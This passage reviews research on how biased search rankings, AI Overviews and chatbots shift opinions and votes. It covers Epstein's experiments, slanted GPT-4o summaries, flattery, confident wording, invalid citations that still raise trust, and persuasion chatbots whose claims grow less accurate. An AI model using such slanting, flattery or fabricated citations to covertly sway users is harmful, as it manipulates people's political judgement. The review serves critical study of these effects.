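The second experiment put a biased box above balanced results. Among the 119 people who saw a box, VMP was 38.6%, which would be a shift of about 19 percentage points if they began evenly split. The boxes were explicit. One read "Julia Gillard is the better candidate" and included a supporting quotation from a web page. The shift on the 11-point scale was only 0.26 standard deviations, which makes the effect look much smaller than 38.6% does.

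Readers of the box changed their vote, but their ratings of trust and likeability did not shift significantly in favour of the promoted candidate. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to how little information the box contained. Participants had no stake in an Australian election, so they may instead have used the box as a tie-breaker or voted the way they guessed the researchers wanted. Either would weaken the comparison with voters who have to live with the result.

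The third experiment replaced the screen with Dyslexa, a simulation of Amazon's Alexa that gave spoken answers to questions about the 2019 Australian election. Participants picked their questions from a list of ten.

- **One answer** produced a VMP of 43.8% among 142 people.
- **Four answers**, all biased the same way, produced 59.5% among 153 people.
- **Six answers**, all biased the same way, produced 65.8% among 145 people. When one of the six favoured the other candidate, the figure was 50.0%, among 154 people.

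In one version, Dyslexa said that Scott Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, while Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. In the other version, the researchers swapped the names. At least one version of each answer was therefore false, and participants could not find out which. An American who prefers the candidate described as friendlier to America is responding sensibly to the answer. The experiment shows that people act on invented facts from a voice assistant, but it shows much less about framing.

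Noticing bias had a different effect here than with rankings. Among people who heard four biased answers, VMP was 21.7% for the 36 who noticed the bias and 75.0% for the 117 who did not. In the answer-box experiment, the figures were 12.5% and 44.4%. With six spoken answers, there was almost no gap. The researchers did not assign people to notice the bias, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

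### Objections, and how Epstein answers them

Most of the criticism concerns how much the laboratory differs from ordinary life. The participants were usually undecided people judging foreign politicians they had never heard of. Epstein replies that undecided voters settle close elections, and that the Indian experiment used real voters in a real campaign. This fairly answers the claim that the effect exists only for obscure candidates, but it doesn't support the larger shifts measured in the American experiments, because the shift in India was much smaller.

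The rankings were also extreme. In the undisguised versions, the other side did not begin to dominate until halfway through the 30 results, and people opened only about four. A real search about a well-known candidate would usually mix news reports, official pages and criticism near the top. Epstein and Li respond that Kadoodle leaves out search suggestions and answer boxes, which could add to the bias on a real page, and that useful rankings always favour something. Both points may be right, but neither is evidence of how one-sided real results are.

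Participants gave their final answers within minutes of searching. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that the effect might be transient and that some laboratory shifts last only hours. They expected repeated exposure to make it stronger and more stable, as advertising does for brands. A later paper, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, reports larger shifts after several exposures to similarly biased content, but a shift that grows with each exposure could still fade once the exposures stop.

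Participants also had no other source to consult during the experiment. Epstein responds that a campaign can answer a hostile advertisement with its own, but can't buy a counter-ranking from a search engine that handles about 90% of searches. He is right that competitors have no equivalent tool. They can still reach the same voters through television, canvassers and friends, though, and the experiments don't measure how much of the shift would remain if they did.

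### From the laboratory to millions of votes

Epstein and Robertson offered a formula for the largest winning margin, *W*, that biased rankings could overturn in a two-candidate race:

$$W = i \times u \times \text{VMP}$$

Here *i* is the share of voters who are online and *u* is the share of those who are undecided. The formula assumes that undecided voters start out evenly split. Biased rankings then move half of *i* × *u* × VMP from one candidate to the other. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin changes by *i* × *u* × VMP. With 80% of voters online, 10% of them undecided and a VMP of 25%, biased rankings could overturn a margin of 2%. With the Indian figure of 10.6%, that margin falls to about 0.85%, which would still decide some elections if every undecided voter online saw the biased results and the effect lasted until polling day.

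Epstein has since made much stronger claims. In an essay for ProMarket, he wrote that Google had probably been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper contains a similar number, but it is the share of national elections that candidates win by less than 3%. Rankings could have swung elections that close, but they did not necessarily do so. In his Senate testimony, Epstein said that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016.

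A claim like that needs evidence that real rankings were biased, that undecided voters saw them and that those voters then voted differently. For the first part, Epstein relies on a monitoring project that in 2022 recorded more than 2.5 million search results, suggestions and other items from the computers of 2,742 voters in ten swing states. This is a sensible way to find out what people see, but as an audit it can't show how anyone voted. The vote totals depend on applying shifts measured in the laboratory to real elections, and no experiment has tested that step.

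### Does the order matter, or what people read?

*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, the thirteenth study in Epstein's series, lists several partial or full replications of the original effect. Explaining the effect is harder. People might give extra credit to a page because it ranks first, which would be a form of the primacy effect. Or the ranking might matter only because it affects which pages they open.

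Tim Draws and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), a preregistered study whose plan was published before data collection. They showed people with mild views on five debated topics a set of results that was balanced overall, and varied how strongly the order favoured one side. Attitude change did not differ with the degree of ranking bias. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to move towards the majority view among the results they had examined, which suggests that exposure to a view influenced them more than the order of the results.

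This finding may be compatible with Epstein's. In his experiments, people opened about four of 30 results, mostly from the top, so a biased order meant they read almost entirely one side. If Draws and colleagues are right, the same people would have changed their views much less after reading a few pages from each side. Their exploratory result needs a direct test, though, because people choose which results to examine and may choose ones they were already inclined to accept.

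Wang, He and colleagues (2026) also tested biased rankings in *From SERPs to Sound*, though that wasn't the study's main question. They gave 483 Americans a results page and an AI-generated podcast on the same debated topic, with some seeing the page first and others the podcast. Each page listed ten results, five from each side, with supporting results first, opposing results first or the two interleaved. Among people who saw the page before the podcast, neither biased order produced a reliable difference from the interleaved one. An AI summary of all ten sources appeared with the results, which may have weakened any effect of the order.

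Some podcasts were one-sided in content, not just in order. Among people who heard the podcast first, supporting episodes raised agreement by 0.64 points more than balanced ones on a seven-point scale. Opposing episodes lowered it by 0.44 points, but that difference could be due to chance. The pattern fits the exposure explanation, but the evidence is weak because each combination of order and bias had only about 80 people, and only two of eight such comparisons were statistically significant.

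Wang and colleagues also report that people who started with the podcast changed their attitudes more. This finding is uncertain because the estimate behind it describes attitudes before participants had seen or heard anything, and the parts of the statistical model that measure change showed no significant effect of order.

Researchers outside Epstein's group have also tested answer boxes. Wang and colleagues cite *Investigating the influence of featured snippets on user attitudes*, by Markus Bink and colleagues (2023), as evidence that snippets can shift views on debated topics. Ramona Ludolph and colleagues (2016) studied the information box beside Google's results, using equal numbers of pages for and against vaccination. According to Epstein and colleagues, people who received a box that was easier to understand learned more about vaccination and judged online information more critically.

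### What carries over to AI answers

The biased box above balanced links is the closest match to an AI Overview. It shows that a short, prominent conclusion can sway some uncommitted people even when the pages below offer both sides. But the researchers wrote a flat endorsement for an election that readers didn't care about. An answer engine is more likely to describe both candidates and stress some of their policies over others. None of these experiments tested that kind of emphasis.

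Epstein's explanation for the effect may matter more for AI answers than his percentages do. About 86% of searches are for simple facts, by the estimate he uses, and the right answer is nearly always at the top. He argues that this daily experience teaches people to trust the top result even when their question has no settled answer. In one experiment, his team scattered the answers to simple questions randomly through the results, and participants were less affected by political bias in the rankings. If he is right, an answer engine's accuracy on simple facts will also make readers trust its answers on contested votes more.

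The two answer-box experiments also suggest that an answer's influence depends on the links below it. A biased box changed people's views when it appeared above balanced results, but added little when the results shared its bias. Epstein and colleagues suspected that the biased rankings in the first experiment had already persuaded nearly everyone who could be persuaded. If so, an AI summary of a one-sided results page would change few minds that the page alone would not. A one-sided answer would pose a larger risk when the pages themselves disagree.

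## Experiments that vary how an AI answer is framed

Since Epstein's experiments, researchers have tested AI-written answers that favour one side through emphasis rather than open endorsement. They have also varied the answers' tone, citations and accompanying warnings.

### The same results under opposite summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran the closest test so far of a slanted AI Overview. (This is not the Xu who measured how often AI Overviews appear.) In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

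A control group of about 400 people saw only the search results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word AI Overview, either at the top of the page or in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written these summaries from the 12 results, and was instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. A summary about fluoride might mention only stronger teeth, but the control group could find all of its information in the results.

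Participants then used six-point scales to rate how good, beneficial and wise the practice was, how likely they were to do it themselves, and how strongly they supported restricting it. In the table, positive numbers mean a more favourable view of the practice, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Benefit summary vs no summary | Harm summary vs no summary | Benefit summary, top vs middle | Harm summary, top vs middle |
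|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38* | −0.40* | +0.15 | −0.26* |
| Intention | +0.15 | −0.35* | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Policy view | +0.06 | −0.34* | −0.03 | −0.10 |

The shifts in attitude are small, equivalent to *d* values of 0.25 and 0.27, and close to the 0.26 that Epstein's biased answer box produced. For a company that can choose the slant, the difference between the two versions matters more than either shift alone. Readers of a benefit summary ended up 0.77 points more favourable than readers of a harm summary, or about half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen reader of the benefit summary would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of the harm summary about 64% of the time.

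Xu, Dash and colleagues found that the summaries, tested as a set, affected all three outcomes. When each type was tested separately, only the harm summaries significantly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The harm effect was not significantly larger than the benefit effect on any outcome, however, so the experiment does not show that harm summaries persuade better than benefit summaries. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a *d* of about 0.20. The benefit summaries' effects were only 0.09 on intentions and 0.04 on policy support, so the experiment could easily have missed them.

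Anchoring predicts that a summary will have a larger effect at the top of the page than in the middle. This held for attitudes but not for intentions or policy, and in individual comparisons the difference was significant only for harm summaries. The estimates imply that a harm summary lowered attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle, so moving a summary down the page seems to weaken its effect without removing it.

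A summary that adds no information may still change people's views through repetition, since a page with a benefit summary devotes more words to benefits. People may also have read the summary instead of the results. They spent about the same time on the page with or without a summary, so anyone who read the extra 100 words probably read less of the rest. No group saw a one-sided paragraph by a human author, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label contributed. Some of the material was also factually wrong, so in those cases the experiment measured more than the effect of framing. The researchers told the affected participants about the errors afterwards.

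Benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the subject, which fits Epstein's results, and on people who trusted AI more. But the researchers asked about familiarity and trust after people had seen the page, which may have affected their answers. Participants rated harm summaries as more useful than benefit summaries but did not trust them more.

### Slant by default and slant on request

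Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, compared the effects of *latent bias* and *prompting bias*. Latent bias is whatever slant the model acquired in training, plus any the company has added, and people get it when they ask an ordinary question. Prompting bias is slant that somebody asks for.

In one experiment, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's accounts. Others read accounts that GPT-4o wrote with either no political instruction or an instruction to adopt a liberal or conservative perspective. All the accounts were factually accurate.

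Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the replies from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

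All three differences were statistically significant. The default account moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal one, which is the most direct evidence so far that an accurate answer to a neutral request can shift opinion. But this evidence is fragile, because when Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default account had no significant effect on any of them. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group.

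Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline, so the experiment shows that GPT-4o's accounts left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but not which was closer to balanced. The researchers also found a liberal slant in GPT-4o's default accounts of other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may lean differently.

The liberal framing shifted the views of readers of every ideology, while the conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives. People's tendency to resist accounts that clash with their politics can't explain why conservatives accepted the liberal version. The researchers suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with the model's political leaning. If so, the difference came from the quality of the texts and reveals little about the readers.

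Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had half expected to find no effect. He thinks one appeared because few people know about these events, and that accounts of the September 11 attacks would probably not have changed anyone's opinion. Fluoridation may fall between the two, since many people have heard of it but don't have settled views.

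Conversations with slanted chatbots have produced similar results. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants changed their opinions and budget allocations to match the chatbot's bias, regardless of which party they supported. The budget task is useful because, unlike an agreement scale, it required participants to make trade-offs.

### Biased sources and flattery

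A company can also slant an answer by controlling which pages the model reads. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an AI search tool that had information either for or against the system and used either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. Varying the information and tone independently let them test whether flattery has an effect of its own.

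It did, but less than the biased information, which had a strong effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by either. A test page at Syracuse University, apparently for the same experiment, draws on a separate collection of sources for each side, and users are asked to continue for three to five exchanges. In this design, participants received different facts as well as different emphasis, so the experiment tests omission and framing together.

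Trust in AI made people less susceptible to the biased information, the opposite of what Xu, Dash and colleagues found. Belief in the "machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are more objective and accurate than people, made them more susceptible. This may be because people who trust AI tend to use it more and know its faults, while the machine heuristic is closer to blind faith, but neither experiment tested that explanation. Because the results conflict, it is still unclear whether sceptics of AI are less susceptible to slanted answers.

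Flattery may also make bias harder to notice if users judge a chatbot's neutrality by how pleasant it is. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people who talked to flattering chatbots developed more extreme and more certain attitudes. They tended to see the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

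### Detail and confident wording

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured how the detail and confidence of an AI answer affect people's beliefs. An answer about fluoride, for example, could report one finding or four, and could begin with "I'm not sure" or "undoubtedly". The 304 American participants judged 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions from an online debating forum. They rated their belief in each statement from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response.

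The low-detail responses contained one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while the high-detail ones contained at least two of each. The researchers also wrote each response in a hedged, a plain and an emphatic tone. The AI was always right on factual claims, and on opinions it supported the participant half the time.

Beliefs moved furthest towards the AI's position after a plainly worded response, by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 after an emphatic response and 10.6 after a hedged one. Plain wording also roughly doubled the odds that people would change sides, compared with hedged wording. Emphatic wording did not significantly raise those odds. A company that wanted to influence people would therefore gain nothing by making its system sound more certain than a chatbot normally does.

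Greater detail added about 4 points to the shift and more than doubled the odds of changing sides. The detailed responses had more facts, statistics and citations all at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. Extra facts are also a good reason to change one's mind. On the factual claims, participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80%.

Participants misidentified which side the AI had taken in about 10% of trials. Their belief moved away from the AI's position in 19% of trials, or 12% when Wu and colleagues used the position participants thought the AI had taken. The participants were unusual in that 85% had a degree and 94% had at least moderate trust in AI. People who distrust AI might react differently to the same wording.

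### Citations and signs of doubt

Readers also judge an answer by features outside its text, such as links and coloured highlighting. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several of these features on a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Aral and colleagues cite this experiment for the effect of wrong links. Participants read real text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, including gun control, immigration and how often adults need vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was.

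Adding references raised trust, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or made up, even though participants could have clicked on them to check. References increased trust most among people without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology. How much this matters in practice depends on how often deployed engines cite pages that don't support their statements, which only audits can measure.

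References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. People may already have firm views on most of those last six subjects. If so, invalid citations would do the most harm on questions where readers have little other basis for judging an answer.

Marking uncertain passages in orange reduced trust. Trust also fell, though by less, when the researchers also marked confident passages in green. Together with the weak effect of hedged wording in Wu and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that any sign of doubt makes an AI answer less influential. That is good if the doubtful passages really are less reliable, but it also gives companies a commercial reason to leave such markings out.

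Li and Aral found that an explanation of how AI search works had no effect on average, but it made people with less education more willing to share the answers and raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The explanation was Google's own text, in which the company assured readers that high-quality web results reduce errors, so for inexperienced users it seems to have worked more like an advertisement than a disclosure.

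All of these are effects on trust. The researchers did not measure whether opinions about gun control or immigration changed. People who trusted AI answers more also spent less time on them, which could make those people more vulnerable to slanted answers, but this was a correlation, not an experimental result.

### Labels and warnings

Li and Aral showed some participants identical text labelled as ordinary search results, and people trusted it slightly more than the version labelled as AI. This result is uncertain because it failed one of their statistical checks.

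There is better evidence that labels don't change persuasion. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* similarly reports that a misleading text about trickle-down economics influenced people whether they thought its source was a human or an AI.

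A label that reads "AI Overview" is therefore unlikely to protect anyone from a slanted summary, but a more specific warning can work better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

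Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- **A blank screen.** Agreement with the mistaken belief then fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.
- **A general notice** that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct them. It had no detectable effect.
- **A partisan warning** that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed. Agreement fell by 0.93 points, so the conversation was 23% less persuasive.
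- **A stronger partisan warning** with facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. Agreement fell by 0.86 points, a reduction in persuasion of 28%. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%.

The strong warning also cut the share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken belief from 34% to 22%. Transcripts show that these participants wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Epstein's alerts about biased rankings worked similarly, by naming the candidate the page favoured. The ineffective general notice is much closer to the disclaimers chatbots usually carry.

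ChatGPT was defending the expert consensus in this experiment, so by making people more resistant to its arguments, the warning left them further from that consensus. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test whether such a warning helps people tell a slanted answer from a fair one. If it only makes them more suspicious, politicians could use accusations of bias to discredit accurate answers that they dislike.

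### Chatbots with orders to persuade

The largest experiments on AI and opinion tested deliberate persuasion, which is more forceful than framing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which position to argue for.

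The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would raise this to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence persuaded people more than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

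When models made more claims, they also made more mistakes. In the most persuasive combination, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to have been a by-product. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", and telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive.

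The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training of the model, because both versions were probably the same size. A routine update could therefore change how strongly a company's system influences people, perhaps without the company intending or measuring the change.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises a study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and the effect was larger among people who had opposed that candidate. The shift exceeded 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai put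 the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point.

Chatbots argue well even by expert standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

Asking an answer engine a neutral question differs from taking part in these experiments, where the models argued for an assigned conclusion over several rounds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the average conversation lasted nine minutes. A resident who asks about fluoride may read one paragraph, and the model has no assigned conclusion unless the company has given it one. People who use a chatbot to learn about political issues gain about as much knowledge as people who search the web, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively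 as self-directed internet search* (2025).

The neutral question may be riskier in one respect. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The resident expects information, and so has less reason to watch for persuasion.

The results can be roughly compared on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested single 200-word messages that openly argued a case. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than these messages, which implies that the messages moved people by about 7 points. Xu, Dash and colleagues' summaries moved attitudes by 0.38 to 0.40 on a six-point scale, equal to 7.5 to 8 points out of 100. The effect of the default slant in the history experiment was about 2.5 points.

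By these numbers, a one-sided summary shifted people's views about as much as an openly persuasive argument twice as long, and a model's unprompted slant shifted them perhaps a third as much. The comparison is loose because the countries, subjects and questions all differed. Many people's views on raw milk and artificial sweeteners are also easy to change.

### Forced exposure, invented pages and single sessions

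Nearly everyone in these experiments read an answer because a researcher put it in front of them. Xu, Dash and colleagues' pages listed search results that people could not open. Outside the laboratory, people can skip the summary, open a link or close the page, so the average effect across all searches is probably smaller. Experiments with fixed pages also can't test what happens when an answer follows the slant of the user's own question.

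Xu, Dash and colleagues also gave the invented pages invented addresses, such as factcenter.com, so that the reputation of real publishers would not affect the results. This meant that readers could not give extra weight to a health agency or discount a campaign group. On a real page, readers weigh a summary against names they recognise, some of which the summary may cite.

The summaries were also more one-sided than most companies would want. GPT-4o was instructed to mention only benefits or only harms, whereas a typical answer about fluoride would include at least some of both. The history experiment is the only one here that measured the effect of a model's ordinary output, and it found the smallest shift in opinion.

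Almost all the researchers measured opinions within minutes and never contacted the participants again. The persuasion studies are exceptions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third did. If the shift from a one-sided summary faded at the same rate, about 0.15 of the original 0.38 points would be left, a *d* of roughly 0.1. The effect of reading a paragraph once might fade faster than the effect of a nine-minute conversation.

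Repeated exposure could work in the other direction. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who interacted repeatedly with biased AI systems became more biased, although the tasks had little in common with reading search answers. Karell suggested to Dolan that small effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot. To test this, researchers would have to give the same people slanted answers for weeks or months, on subjects those people chose to look up, and track their opinions throughout.

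## Experiments that compare AI answers with ordinary web search

The framing experiments compared one AI answer with another, or with a page without one. But people who don't ask an answer engine usually search the web instead. In other experiments, researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or a search engine, let them look something up, and compare what they know or believe afterwards.

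### Chatbots in the 2024 British election

The largest comparison on politics is *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, which combines a survey with randomized trials. Lennart Luettgau wrote it with colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks.

In the four days after the general election of July 2024, the researchers surveyed 2,499 eligible voters. Of the 1,024 chatbot users among them, 32% had asked a chatbot about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks, or about 13% of the whole sample. The researchers also asked all respondents to pick their sources of political information from a list. Only 9% picked chatbots, compared with 29% for internet search and 54% for television.

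Luettgau and colleagues describe the 13% as people who sought information relevant to their vote. The survey option was broader than that. It covered any question about "UK current affairs or political issues", so someone who asked about a rail strike would count. Much political use of chatbots has little to do with choosing a party. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of chatbot conversations, found that seeking information, writing and handling documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages, and that a substantial share concerned paperwork for public institutions.

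Chatbot use has grown since 2024. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots. About 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, used them to search for information of any kind.

Of the British respondents who had used chatbots for politics, 47% thought the replies had influenced their perspective. Among those who reported a political direction, 63% said it was liberal. The trials are better evidence, because people often don't know what changed their minds.

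### What people learned

For the main trial, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 1,147 UK residents online. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then researched two randomly assigned topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The two topics they had not researched served as a comparison, to account for any change from seeing the statements twice.

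People became slightly better informed with either tool. With a chatbot, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. With search, the changes were 0.08 and 0.10. The difference between the tools was close to zero in the researchers' statistical model, which also accounts for the topics people did not research. The table gives the model's estimates in its own units, not in points on the seven-point scale.

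| Outcome | Effect of researching a topic | Chatbot minus search | 95% interval for that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling true statements from false ones | 0.26 | 0.02 | −0.09 to 0.13 |
| Favouring progressive over conservative policies | 0.23 | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.16 |
| Distrust of institutions, experts, media and technology | −0.08 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |

The results looked similar for all three model families. Chatbot users also finished a little sooner, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8.

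### An interval too wide to prove equality

A difference close to zero doesn't prove that two tools are equal, because a small or noisy study can easily produce one by luck. Researchers who want to demonstrate equality choose a range of differences too small to matter before they see the results. They then compare it with the interval that probably contains the true difference. The usual rule has three outcomes:

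- If the whole interval lies inside the negligible range, the tools are equivalent for practical purposes.
- If the whole interval lies outside it, the tools differ.
- If the two only partly overlap, or the interval is wider than the range on both sides, the question remains open.

Luettgau and colleagues set the negligible range at −0.05 to 0.05. Their interval for knowledge runs from −0.09 to 0.13, past both ends of that range, so it does not settle whether the difference is negligible. In the September 2025 version of the paper, they nevertheless claim no difference on the grounds that the interval "fully encloses" the negligible range. This reverses the rule, which requires the interval to fall inside the range. An interval from −5 to 5 would also enclose the range, but it would be far too imprecise to support a claim of no difference.

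The estimate would have to be much more precise to pass. If it stayed at 0.02, the interval could extend only 0.03 on either side instead of 0.11. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so this would take about

$$\left(\frac{0.11}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 13$$

times as many people, or roughly 15,000.

The trial rules out the possibility that chatbots leave people no better informed than before. If the average benefit of research was 0.26, the interval implies that people could have learned anywhere from about 30% less to about two-thirds more from chatbots than from search. Chatbots and search both seem to have helped, but the results don't show which helped more. The researchers also found that a statistical model that ignored the choice of tool fitted the data as well as one that included it, but a modest difference between the tools might not have improved the fit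 noticeably.

Some of the test statements had doubtful labels, which makes a difference between the tools harder to detect. The researchers labelled as true a statement that renewables provide 50% of UK energy, which is about right for electricity but far too high for energy as a whole. They labelled as false a statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had little effect on death rates, although other researchers did publish that claim. Someone who looked these up carefully would be marked wrong with either tool.

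### Why orders to persuade seemed to do nothing

In further trials with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues compared an ordinary GPT-4o with two altered versions. They gave one version the participant's existing views and told it to be as flattering as possible. They told the other to use only true information to argue for one of two opposing sets of policy views, picked at random for each topic. Neither version produced a detectable difference in what people believed. The estimated difference in knowledge was 0.03 (interval −0.06 to 0.12).

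This seems to contradict the persuasion experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found large shifts in opinion, and Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield worked on both papers. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the experiment with Harris and Trump chatbots, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes.

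The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of study measured different things. The persuasion experiments measured how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued for. The statistical model that Luettgau and colleagues describe has a term for whether the chatbot was told to persuade, but none for which side it took. Suppose a chatbot argues for harsher prison sentences to 100 people and for lighter ones to another 100, and everyone moves 10 points towards the side they heard. The average change across all 200 is zero, although the chatbot persuaded everyone.

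The main outcome was also knowledge of facts. A chatbot limited to true information can teach people a lot while arguing for one side, so there is little reason to expect their factual scores to be lower.

The researchers could have missed an effect of flattery for a similar reason. If a flattering chatbot hardens everyone's views, people on opposite sides move in opposite directions and the average stays the same. The researchers did measure what they call extremism, but they counted only people who crossed from one side of the scale to the other, so they would have missed someone who went from mild to complete agreement. These trials therefore give little reason to doubt the persuasion results.

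The UK AI Security Institute's public summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, is less cautious. It suggests that concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", and says the benefits held up even when a chatbot tried to persuade. It acknowledges that the study covered only one country and a few models in short sessions, and that models change with every release. The last limitation matters a good deal here because the models tested date from 2024.

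### Crime rates and vaccines

An American study, *AI chatbots and political learning*, reached a similar result. Taylor and Richey ran two preregistered experiments on nationally representative samples, one about US crime rates and the other about vaccine safety. They assigned participants to ChatGPT, Google or a useful extra group that got no outside help.

People who used ChatGPT learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned. They did about as well on both measures as people who used Google. Taylor and Richey also report that using ChatGPT directly improved people's comprehension of what they had researched, compared with Google. The evidence from both countries suggests that people who look up a political fact with a chatbot usually become better informed, and that any gap between chatbots and search is small for such questions.

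### When the answer is wrong

An average across many questions can hide what happens on the few an AI system gets wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, deliberately included such a question in their experiment. They asked 90 Americans to act as the owner of a delivery service and choose one sports utility vehicle from each pair. The better vehicle had more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a search engine based on Microsoft's Bing, and others used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

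On four routine pairs, people using the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for people using web search. They were right 95% of the time, compared with 92% for search users, a difference that could be due to chance. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task specified cargo space with the rear seats down, but the AI tool tended to report the 4Runner's space with the seats up, which made one of the roomiest vehicles look like one of the smallest. On this pair, 93% of search users chose correctly, compared with 47% of people using the AI tool.

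The query log explains the drop. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked only one question about the fifth pair. Of those 30, 23 received a wrong answer and 7 a right one, and all of them chose accordingly. Nobody who saw a wrong measurement asked about it again, even though the figure was oddly small for a large vehicle. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

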